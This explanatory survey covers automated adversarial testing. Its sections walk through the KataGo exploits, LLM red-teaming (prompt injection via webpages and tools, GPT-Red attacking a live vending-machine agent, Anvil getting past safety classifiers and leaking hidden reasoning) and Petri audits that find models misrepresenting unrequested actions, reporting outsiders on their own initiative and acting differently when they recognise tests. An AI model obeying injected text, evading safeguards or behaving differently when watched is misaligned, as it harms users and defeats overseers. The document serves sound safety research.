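Some observers suggested that KataGo was only following the human custom of stopping when the outcome is clear and agreeing which stones are dead. KataGo has optional settings that make it do this, but the team had switched them off, and the scoring rules were the ones used most often in KataGo's training. The test was therefore fair, but the exploit still depended on one scoring convention, and the prober could no longer win once KataGo searched 32 or more positions per move.

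The team then wrote a patch by hand that forbids KataGo to pass while it has a legal move outside territory that no sequence of enemy moves could take. The patched program was only slightly weaker, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search. The prober lost all 1,000 games it played against the patched program.

Even this small change created a new weakness. In some Go positions, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass, which the patched program can't do. Another prober, which started from the weights of an early version of KataGo, learned to set up such positions and consistently beat the patched version, but lost to the original. A tester who finds a failure in a patched system therefore has to check whether it also occurs without the patch.

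### The cyclic exploit

FAR AI, the research group behind the project, says on its page of sample games, *Cyclic attack*, that the patch was meant to force the next prober to learn something more interesting. The new prober, trained through the full curriculum, gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a closed loop, then surrounds and captures the group. Wang and colleagues tested it against KataGo at several levels of search, with the prober using 600 visits per move.

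| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Prober's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The results against the original version rule out the patch as the cause. The team estimates that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. At 10 million, a single move can take more than an hour on good consumer hardware. The 72% win rate comes from only 50 games and is consistent with a true rate of about 58% to 83%. The researchers also had to run the largest search on 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits. But neither the small sample nor the parallel search comes close to explaining how a novice-level program could win most of its games.

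Training this prober took much more compute, at 2,223 V100 days, or about 14% of KataGo's total, although it played fewer than 2% as many games. Most of that compute went to KataGo's own deep searches late in the curriculum. A copy of the prober saved after about half of that compute, or 7.6% of KataGo's total, already won 94% of its games against the patched version at 4,096 visits.

The prober's methods changed as its targets got stronger. Early on, it won through key captures that KataGo had misjudged. KataGo could usually have prevented these until a few moves beforehand, and the team's Go expert found no consistent plan behind them. The prober then learned to capture large groups that were short of liberties, which worked well against KataGo without search but hardly ever at 4,096 visits. It settled on loops later, but could not consistently beat a searching KataGo until it learned to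 build traps that took more moves to close. KataGo's last chance to save itself came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in 25 wins sampled from games at low search, and 8.4 moves before it in 25 wins at 10 million visits.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning stayed above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, long after a human player of ordinary skill would have noticed the danger. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that the network passes information about liberties around the loop and cannot detect when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

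Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this by comparing pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. One position had a complete loop and the other a broken one, but the state of the game was otherwise almost the same. A few channels in the 26th layer of KataGo's network responded very differently to the two positions, and earlier layers showed no comparable difference. The network therefore represents complete loops differently from broken ones, but this does not establish that it counts liberties twice.

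More search helps KataGo avoid some losing moves, but not all. In ten positions from games it lost to an earlier version of the prober, KataGo had played the losing move at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

### Telling a weakness from a stronger player

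An opponent may win because it is a stronger player overall, not because it has found a specific weakness. For example, a copy of KataGo could beat the original after more training or with deeper search, without revealing anything about the original's blind spots. This explanation is less likely if the opponent took little compute to train, but a more efficient training method might also produce a stronger player with little compute.

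*Non-transitivity* is better evidence that the prober did not beat KataGo through general skill. Skill is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The Go results form a loop: the prober beats KataGo, KataGo would beat certain people, and those people beat the prober. FAR AI's *Human games* records that a novice on the research team beat the cyclic prober by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing prober by more than 250 points in both games. A prober with enough general skill to beat KataGo should have easily beaten a novice as well.

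The games with people were not quite fair to the prober, because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the novice would have changed the result, since the prober's methods carry over poorly even between versions of KataGo, but they did not test this. Still, the same program with the same model beat KataGo and lost to the novice, so the three players do form a loop in which KataGo beats the novice, the novice beats the prober, and the prober beats KataGo.

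This loop is also surprising because it includes a program that beats professionals. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve, so loops should mostly involve weak players.

Which robot runner did better also depended on its opponent. The ordinary runner did better than the masked one against a normal blocker but far worse against the prober. Timbers and colleagues found the same pattern with their two versions of AlphaZero. One won only 23% of its games against the other but was harder to exploit, losing about 20% of games to its prober, compared with about 40% for the stronger version. A developer who compared the two only by playing them against each other would have chosen the version with the larger known weakness.

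### Transfer to other programs and to people

Each prober trained so closely on one target that, to some extent, it learned the quirks of that network. The cyclic prober worked well against a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but badly against a much earlier one. The passing prober became more specialised the longer it trained. It had once beaten an older KataGo in more than 90% of games, but eventually won only about 22% against it.

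Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic prober, without retraining it, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. The prober was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

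A person was much better at transferring the exploit. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the prober's game records and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a public Go server, a custom version of KataGo whose operators had no connection to the project. In the remaining game the capture worked, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a top professional could expect to beat anyone. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* called the result a rare Go win for humans since the program AlphaGo's victory in 2016.

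Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096. Nine games is very few, but the contrast with the prober's 6.1% win rate suggests that Leela Zero shared much more of KataGo's weakness than the automated transfer test had shown. Pelrine understood the idea behind the trap and could adapt it to a different opponent, while the prober had learned only one way of building it, fitted to KataGo's replies.

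Other players have since used the same exploit against the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. They needed neither access to the new target's network nor many games to learn from. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could learn an exploit on an open program and then use it on a closed one.

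## Testing language models with other language models

A tester who uses one language model to probe another has no rules like those of Go to determine who has won. The tester must therefore define what counts as a failure, and then find a way to recognise failures among thousands of replies.

### The probing loop

The tester starts with a *threat model*, which specifies what the prober may control and which outcomes count as failures. Each scenario in GPT-Red's training had its own. According to OpenAI, the prober might control part of a file, a banner on a webpage, the body of an email or the output of a tool.

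In a harmless example of one round, the target is an AI assistant that a user has asked to summarise a webpage, and the prober controls one paragraph of the page. The prober tries to write that paragraph so that the summary urges its reader to exercise daily, which the user never asked for. After the target reads the page and writes its summary, a third model, the judge, decides whether the summary urges daily exercise. If it does, a stranger's text has changed what the assistant told its user, and an attacker could try the same method with a more dangerous goal.

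If the prober learns by reinforcement learning, the round ends with a training update that adjusts its weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. A *prompted* prober is a general model that works from instructions, with no special training. Its weights stay the same, but it can read the target's replies and change its next attempt.

Perez and colleagues (2022) needed only one classifier for this loop because they were looking only for offensive replies. A single classifier can't cover prompt injection, because an attacker might want the target to do almost anything. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave each goal its own question for the judge. They used language models to invent a long list of varied goals and questions, and to derive more from an existing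 collection of human attack attempts. Most of these starting examples would fail as attacks, but that didn't matter because the prober's training was meant to make them work.

### A reward for success, validity and novelty

A good reward favours attempts that succeed, keep to the threat model and differ from earlier attempts. Published rewards vary in their details, but a simple one with all three terms is

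R = V × S × (1 + λN).

V is 1 if the attempt is valid, meaning it kept to the threat model, and 0 otherwise. S is the judge's score for success, from 0 to 1. N measures how much the attempt differs from earlier ones, also from 0 to 1, and the constant λ sets how much that difference counts.

Without V, the prober could earn rewards even when the assistant hadn't failed. In the webpage example, a prober that could rewrite the user's request would ask for exercise advice. The judge would answer "yes", although the assistant had done what its user seemed to want.

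Beutel and colleagues set S to the probability that the judge gave to the answer "yes". An attempt that nearly works therefore scores higher than one that comes nowhere close, so the prober can start learning before its first full success. The chess prober that Timbers and colleagues trained got no such partial credit, and it learned nothing from targets it never beat.

When the goal was to draw out unsafe content, Beutel and colleagues averaged two scores:

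S = 0.5 × (score for this goal) + 0.5 × (score for breaking a general content policy).

The second score came from OpenAI's moderation system, which detects many kinds of unsafe text. Using both scores discourages replies that match the goal but are harmless. But because the scores are averaged, a prober still gets half the reward when a reply does well on only one of them. A reply that scores 0.1 for the goal and 0.9 from the moderation system gets 0.5, the same as a reply that scores 0.5 on each.

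### Collapse onto one trick

Reinforcement learning tends to make a prober repeat one trick, like the 2022 prober that put the same word in most of its questions. Training makes a rewarded trick more frequent, so it earns more rewards, and the prober hardly ever tries anything else. By contrast, Beutel and colleagues note that prompted probers produce varied attacks that are much less likely to succeed.

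The novelty term is meant to break this cycle. Suppose the prober has an old trick with S = 0.9 and N = 0, and a new one with S = 0.5 and N = 0.9. If λ is 0, the reward is 0.9 for the old trick and 0.5 for the new one, so switching would lower the prober's reward. If λ is 1, the reward for the new trick rises to 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95, which is more than the 0.9 for the old one.

Multiplying novelty by success matters because with V × (S + λN), a completely new attempt that never worked would earn 1 when λ is 1, more than the old trick earns. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes earlier automated probers that often either repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work.

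The tester also has to decide what counts as different. Beutel and colleagues found that giving the prober many goals made its attacks differ in subject, which was enough to score well on the usual measures of diversity. But when they read the attacks, they found that the prober used a fairly small set of tactics for all of its goals. So they had it write attacks in a series, showed it its earlier attempts, and rewarded each attack for succeeding and for differing from those before it. Their measure of difference focused on style and tactics, so the prober couldn't earn the reward by changing only the subject of an attack. They also rewarded it for staying fairly close to the example it had received for each goal, which kept attacks on different goals from becoming alike.

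The resulting attacks were considerably more varied than those of earlier general methods and still highly effective. But the prober explores only the differences that its measure can detect. Two attacks that score as different may exploit the same weakness in the target, and a developer who counts them as two findings will overestimate how much the test has covered.

### Learning to fool the judge

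The prober's reward comes from the judge's score, so a harmless reply that the judge wrongly scores as a failure earns the same reward as a real failure. Suppose one tactic produces a real failure in 5% of attempts, while another produces harmless replies that the judge scores as failures in 60% of attempts. Even if the judge correctly scores every real failure, it will reward the second tactic twelve times as often. Training will then shift the prober towards the second tactic, and its measured success rate will rise while it finds fewer real failures.

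False alarms are a problem even without training. Suppose the target fails in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe replies. In 100,000 attempts, the judge will catch 90 of the 100 failures and flag 999 safe replies, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. Training makes this worse. The 1% is an average over ordinary replies, but training steers the prober toward the unusual ones that the judge gets wrong, so the accuracy a tester measured before training may not hold afterwards.

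The best protection is to test for outcomes that an ordinary program can check, such as whether an agent changed a price or sent a file. If the tester does need a judge, a different one that played no part in training can rescore the prober's successes, and people can read a sample of them. The studies of correlated errors found that a judge from another model family will still share some of the first one's mistakes, so rescoring only reduces the problem.

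Judges also miss real failures. These errors are harder to notice because the prober gets no reward for the failures a judge misses and soon stops producing them. Human review helps less as the subject matter becomes more specialised. OpenAI lists this as one of the method's limits and notes that as models become more capable, people need more knowledge to judge whether an output is dangerous.

### GPT-Red

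OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training probers by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in an agent that clicks and types in the user's browser. GPT-Red, from July 2026, is a much larger effort of the same kind.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red together with a varied population of targets. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for causing a valid failure and rewarded the targets for both resisting the attack and completing their user's task, so the targets gained nothing by refusing to work. An early version of GPT-Red found a previously unknown class of prompt injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1.

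By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used these attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resists them far better. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI refuses to release GPT-Red outside the company. Withholding it limits misuse but also stops outside researchers from repeating the tests.

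The best-known result comes from OpenAI's internal copy of a prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues designed. People and GPT-Red separately attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, none of which had appeared in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%.

This comparison holds the target, the scenarios and the goals fixed. It also rules out GPT-Red having memorised attacks for those scenarios, although the task was still prompt injection, which it had practised on a huge scale. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement how much time or how many attempts each side had, how skilled the people were, or what feedback they received.

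The number of attempts matters a great deal when the success rate counts scenarios. If each attempt independently has a probability p of working, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.02, at least one of seven attempts succeeds in 13% of scenarios, and at least one of 91 succeeds in 84%. Two equally skilled sides could therefore produce the whole gap if one made thirteen times as many attempts. This is only an illustration, because real scenarios differ in difficulty and real attackers learn from their failures, and a gap of that size probably does reflect some difference in skill. Whether the prober was more skilled or just more persistent may not matter to a developer who wants to find failures before release, but it matters to anyone who reads the figures as a ranking of ability.

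The comparison with people also can't separate the effect of GPT-Red's attack training from the general ability of its underlying model. The ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini do this better, because OpenAI also gave them to GPT-5.5 with instructions but no attack training. GPT-Red succeeded on more of the tasks and used fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but ten tasks are too few to measure the gain precisely.

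OpenAI also tried GPT-Red against an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see which tools the agent used in response to each attack. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and safeguards against them were being tested when it announced the result.

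These successes are unusually solid because no judge is needed to tell whether a price has changed. They are also direct evidence that failures found in a simulation can occur in the live system. However, one agent is too few to show how often that happens, and an ordinary customer wouldn't have had a faithful simulation to practise on.

### Petri and the search for bad behaviour

GPT-Red needed a large training run for one broad kind of attack. A model that is only prompted to probe another can start on a new question within minutes, and the question needn't involve an attacker. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for testing how a model behaves in situations that worry its developers.

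A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a plain-language description of a situation to investigate. A general model called the auditor makes a plan, then writes the target model's background instructions and the user's messages, invents tools and makes up their results. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different path. A judge then scores each transcript for behaviors such as deception, flattery and cooperation with misuse, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

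Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. On an overall score for misaligned behaviour, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best at about 0.15, slightly ahead of GPT-5. GPT-4o, Kimi K2 and two Gemini 2.5 models did worst, at about 0.42 to 0.44. Anthropic calls the results very provisional, and notes that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which makes its score harder to compare with the others.

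Petri is more useful for working out why a model behaves as it does. In one study, the auditor placed models in fictional companies whose files contained evidence of wrongdoing, and recorded whether they tried to report it to outsiders. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest for reporting, at about 0.8. GPT-5 scored about 0.25 in the original scenario, and under 0.05 when its instructions no longer encouraged it to act independently. Some models tried to report "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that they may have been following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. A prober trained to cause as much reporting as possible might have found the same behaviour, but its training would not have rewarded it for running the milder versions that revealed the causes.

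Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) extended the set to 181 seeds and covered newer models. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every seed on every target, which gave 362 transcripts per target. Three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, while Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them to the user.

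Using judges from three companies reduces the effect of any one judge favouring models from its own family, but it doesn't correct mistakes that all three share. The 1,086 scores also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because each seed accounts for six of them. Their absolute values mean little, since they depend on how many of the seeds could trigger the behaviour. Anthropic recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

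Petri's most serious problem is that capable targets often recognise a test and may behave better because of it. Some clues are unavoidable, because a scenario about abusing power has to give the target some power. Others come from the auditor's mistakes, such as contradictory tool results or a temptation too obvious to be real. Anthropic rewrote its seeds to remove these clues and added another model that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back the implausible ones. The rate at which Claude models remarked that they were being tested fell by a median of 21.7% with the new seeds alone, 37.2% with the checking model alone, and 47.3% with both.

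About half of the remarks therefore remained, and a target may also recognise a test without saying so. After the changes to the test, several targets also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The targets themselves hadn't changed, so the lower score was probably due at least partly to the test. The researchers read the transcripts and concluded that some targets had missed the temptation because it now came later and was surrounded by routine material.

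Anthropic released a later version of Petri in May 2026. An add-on called Dish addresses realism more directly by running the target with the same background instructions and surrounding software it has in actual use. The new version also connects to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the company whose models compete in the rankings no longer controls the tool.

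### Two laboratories test each other's models

Before Petri's release, Anthropic had used its auditing agents on a competitor's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public systems, and they published the results in August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

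Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. Of the OpenAI models, o3 was the most robust, whereas GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all in public use at the time, more often complied with misuse requests, including requests about making drugs.

Neither company graded its own models in the exercise, which removed one kind of dependence. But each chose its own tests, so the results can't be used to rank the companies. According to eWeek, OpenAI described the aim as finding out which undesirable things the models tend to do, rather than fully assessing realistic threats. Anthropic's team cautioned that the science of these evaluations was "new and far from mature".

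### Anvil

Anthropic announced Anvil in November 2026. It attacks a model's safeguards, whereas Petri explores behaviour more generally. Many of these safeguards are *safety classifiers*, separate systems that watch for and block dangerous requests and replies. Anvil therefore targets the model and its classifiers together.

According to 智东西's Chinese news report *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel, and each one revises its attempts in response to what the target does. Researchers can supply some general strategies to start from. Anthropic compared Anvil with people in three areas.

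| Test | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past biology safeguards: 8 questions, 3 generations of classifiers | Best result tied with Anvil's in 1 of 24 pairs | More serious failures in 23 of 24 pairs |
| Getting a protected model to carry out simulated cyberattacks: 6 tasks, 4 versions of the target | 2 valid successes in 22 pairs tried | 24 of 24 pairs |
| First substantial leak of a model's hidden reasoning | About 102,200 requests | 435 requests |

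Anvil faced its strongest human competition in the biology test. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports the same result without naming the system, and explains that the comparison was with the best submission to reward schemes that ran from April to September 2026. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the people had weeks or months. 智东西 reports that testers in one of these schemes spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly serious failure on only one of the eight questions.

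Anvil also found more serious failures on average for the same number of requests, which matters because comparing by elapsed time favors a system that runs many sessions at once. The 24 pairs come from only eight questions, which limits the evidence. Anthropic also set the goal, built the system and decided that it had met the goal.

The cybersecurity test shows how much a result can depend on the definition of success. The outside experts reported 11 successes, but Anthropic counted only two because its definition required the protected model to carry out every step itself. When the company read the records, it found that in the other nine cases the experts had used a helper model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run some of the code.

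That definition is right for deciding whether a particular model's safeguards hold, but it is too strict for estimating what an attacker could achieve, since a real attacker could also use a helper model. If successes with a helper model count, the experts succeeded in half of the pairs they tried, and the gap between them and Anvil is much smaller.

Anvil needed 435 requests to get its first leak, about 1/235 as many as the people needed. This is the most striking figure but probably the least reliable, because each side has only one first success and its timing depends heavily on luck. A better measure is Anvil's progress after it had sent as many requests as the people needed for their first leak, when it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The worst leaks the two sides found were about equally serious, so Anvil's advantage was in speed and coverage.

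Some of Anvil's success depended on its tools. Anthropic's previous automated system could rewind conversations but had no tools for examining the classifiers' scores or exploring complex strategies. On a similar budget, it completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anvil completed 118. A prober that can see those scores has a form of grey-box access, because it can tell when a blocked attempt came close to succeeding. An outside attacker would usually learn only that the attempt had failed, so Anvil's speed may overstate how quickly outsiders could find the same weaknesses.

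Developers can also use Anvil to measure how well imperfect safeguards work. Anthropic counted how many requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions had extracted substantial hidden reasoning. For Opus 5.5, the number rose from 2,631 with an early set of classifiers to 9,003 with the current ones, and for Fable 5.1 it rose from 1,254 to 3,764. Over similar updates, the share of fixed, prerecorded attacks that the classifiers missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. A determined attacker could still get through with about three times as many requests as before, but a developer who ran only the fixed attacks would have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

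### Training a prober or prompting one

Training a prober takes a lot of computing power at the start but saves some afterwards. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest runs of post-training (the training that follows pretraining), but GPT-Red then needed fewer tokens than a prompted GPT-5.5 to attack a coding agent. Anvil needs no such training, but on the hardest cybersecurity tasks it sent the target about 2,800 messages per task. Training is therefore easiest to justify when the developer needs a very large number of attacks of one kind, as OpenAI did to train GPT-5.6. A prompted prober is the obvious choice for a question that comes up once.

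A prompted prober also generally improves when its underlying model does. 智东西 reports that Anvil usually succeeded more often when it ran on a stronger Claude model, which fits the link Panfilov and colleagues found between general ability and attacking skill. But the tester needs a version of the model that will carry out attacks. When Anthropic left the attacking model's safeguards on, the safeguards blocked 97% of its sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Most outside testers, unlike the model's developer, can't switch these safeguards off, so they may have to use weaker open models or train their own prober.

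Prompting is better suited than training to exploring unfamiliar kinds of failure. GPT-Red needed a set of scenarios, rules and success checks before it could learn anything, whereas Petri can investigate whatever a researcher can describe in a paragraph. But Petri's coverage depends on its 181 seeds, and if nobody has written a seed for some kind of failure, the auditor will find it only by accident.

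Human testers also still use a wider range of strategies than their number of successes suggests. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of human and Anvil attacks on the biology classifiers into 54 strategies. Both sides had used 30 of them, only people had used 18, and only Anvil had used 6. This count would miss any distinctions that Claude overlooked. Anvil carried out its strategies better, with higher average scores on 21 of the 30 shared strategies and a median score of 0.65 on those only it had used, compared with 0.38 on those only people had used. Still, a developer who replaced its human testers with Anvil would have lost a third of the known strategies, even if most of those were weak.

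A test's realism depends more on its design than on whether the prober was trained. GPT-Red's threat models limited it to things a real attacker might control, and it succeeded against a live agent. Petri's targets mostly deal with invented people and tools, and often notice this. Anvil attacks the same classifiers that protect real users, so Anthropic could compare Anvil's results with actual use. As Anvil's attacks on hidden reasoning took more resources, the success rate of extraction attempts in real traffic fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5, and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. Anthropic was improving other safeguards at the same time and doesn't credit Anvil with the whole fall, but the safeguards that did better against Anvil also did better against people.

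## Training simulated traffic to make a vehicle or aircraft system fail

A self-driving car or an aircraft has no opponent, so a prober has to test it by controlling the other vehicles, the pilots or the wind in a simulation. The target reacts as it would in service. Because the target is frozen, its reactions are part of the prober's environment, as KataGo's moves were.

A prober that controls the simulated traffic can nearly always cause a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the target's lane at the last moment. An unavoidable crash reveals no fault in the target, so the paper's method rewards the prober for finding the failures that are most likely to happen.

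### Rewarding likely failures

At each step the simulation is in a state s and the prober picks a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft. A statistical model supplies p(x | s), the probability of that disturbance occurring naturally. The reward is

- log p(x | s) at every step before the end
- R_E at the end, if the target has failed
- −d at the end, if it has not.

R_E is a fixed bonus, and d is the miss distance, such as how close two aircraft came to each other. Including d gives the prober partial credit for near misses.

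Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward is highest for the most probable sequence that ends in failure. Suppose one route to a crash needs a single disturbance with probability 0.0001, and another needs three disturbances with probability 0.1 each. With natural logarithms, the first route reduces the prober's reward by 9.2 and the second by 6.9. The second route therefore earns more, and it is ten times as likely (0.001 against 0.0001). The bonus has to be large enough that the prober first finds a failure and then looks for more probable ones. More severe failures earn no extra reward.

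### Near-collisions under ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace an older system, TCAS. ACAS X warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them whether to climb, descend or hold their vertical course. The researchers counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

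The prototype was a compiled program whose internal state the prober could not access. The prober therefore chose the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the prober could replay them to return to an earlier moment and try different seeds from there. It built a search tree from these attempts, much as KataGo does with moves, and started a new tree for each encounter.

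The seeds determined how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instructions from ACAS X. The pilots obeyed each instruction perfectly, starting five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after later ones. The prober could still vary their turns and airspeed.

The prober found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. Given the same computing time, random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble, and the prober searched 2,000 simulated flights in each for the worst outcome, so the 18% is not a failure rate. Finding no near-collision in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters does not prove safety either. In a separate set of 75 million simulated encounters without a prober, the probability of a near-collision under ACAS X was about 0.00036.

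The details of the failures were more useful than the number found. In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the pilot followed an instruction that had become wrong. In some three-aircraft cases, all three received conflicting messages from one another and ended up with the same instruction. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. This failure had a far higher probability density under the model than one in which an aircraft was boxed in between two others (5.8 × 10⁻⁷ against 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶). Researchers can use densities like these to rank failures, but not as the probability that a failure will happen.

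In a further experiment, the prober ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and earned its bonus only when one failed and the other did not. Across 2,700 encounters, it found 28 flights in which only ACAS X failed, from 10 different starting positions. With the roles reversed, it found 39 flights in which only TCAS failed, from 22 starting positions. This agrees with larger random simulations in which ACAS X was safer overall. The experiment also showed a drawback of ACAS X, which waits longer than TCAS to alert pilots. The delay avoids unnecessary alarms but sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

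Other researchers have since taken the method to self-driving cars and, in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), to maritime systems.

### Turning hostile traffic back into a crash rate

Adaptive stress testing produces a list of failures, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a self-driving car also wants to know how often it will crash. Ordinary simulation could measure this rate in principle, but crashes are so rare that comparing a car with human drivers may take hundreds of millions of miles.

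*Importance sampling* makes the rare events common and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the natural probability of a sequence of traffic x, and q(x) its probability in the hostile simulation. Each crash counts for p(x)/q(x), and the estimated crash rate over n runs is

(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that end in a crash.

Suppose that in 0.001 of natural runs, another driver cuts in so sharply that the target always crashes. A hostile simulation makes this happen in 0.1 of runs, so each crash is weighted by 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. If 10 of 100 runs end in a crash, the estimate is 10 × 0.01/100 = 0.001, which is the natural rate. The typical error from chance is about 30% of that rate. An ordinary simulation would need about 11,100 runs to be as accurate, and 100 runs would most likely produce no crashes.

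The weights are harder to manage in real traffic, where a run contains thousands of decisions. If the prober alters many of them, the weight becomes a product of many ratios. A few runs then dominate the estimate and make it unreliable. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* by altering very few decisions. Most crashes involve only one or two vehicles for a short time, so the researchers left the rest of the traffic to behave naturally.

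Their simulated highway drivers had 33 possible manoeuvres at each one-second step: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. For each manoeuvre, the simulator computes

criticality = natural probability of the manoeuvre × probability that it leads to a crash.

A manoeuvre has zero criticality if nobody makes it or if it is harmless. At each step, the simulator picks at most one vehicle, the one with the highest total criticality. With probability ε, that vehicle still drives naturally. Otherwise, the simulator samples its manoeuvre with probability proportional to criticality. Feng and colleagues altered only about 1.5% to 1.7% of the manoeuvres near the target.

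They tested two simulated cars, one built from standard models of human driving and one trained by reinforcement learning, in runs of 400 metres.

| Target | Runs needed in natural traffic | Runs needed in hostile traffic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from driver models | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 times |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |

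The trained car crashed in 4.6% of hostile runs. In natural traffic, it crashed once per 1.54 million miles, or roughly once in six million runs, so each simulated crash counted, on average, as about 3.5 millionths of a natural one. After weighting, the rates of all five types of crash matched those in natural traffic within the test's precision. The savings are rough estimates. When Feng and colleagues repeated the tests ten times at each of three values of ε, the average saving ranged from about 240 to 390 times for the first car and from 15,000 to 62,000 times for the second.

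### Dense reinforcement learning

In that 2021 system, reinforcement learning covered only simple car-following, and the simulator calculated the danger of other manoeuvres from those results. In 2023, Feng's group published a method in *Nature* for training a neural network to decide when a background vehicle should make a hostile manoeuvre. The rarity of crashes was again the obstacle, because almost all the training data came from moments when nothing could have gone wrong.

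*Dense reinforcement learning* removes the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps the dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light, according to the University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023). The algorithm then joins these moments together, so the reward for a crash passes directly from one critical moment to the one before it, without fading over the uneventful driving in between.

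*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) proves why training only on critical moments helps. If the discarded moments contribute nothing to the training update on average, removing them leaves the average update unchanged and cannot increase the variance. If the size of an update also doesn't depend on whether a moment is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least 1/P, where P is the share of critical moments. So if one moment in 10,000 is critical, the variance falls at least 10,000-fold. The second condition is most plausible early in training, when the network's weights are still close to random.

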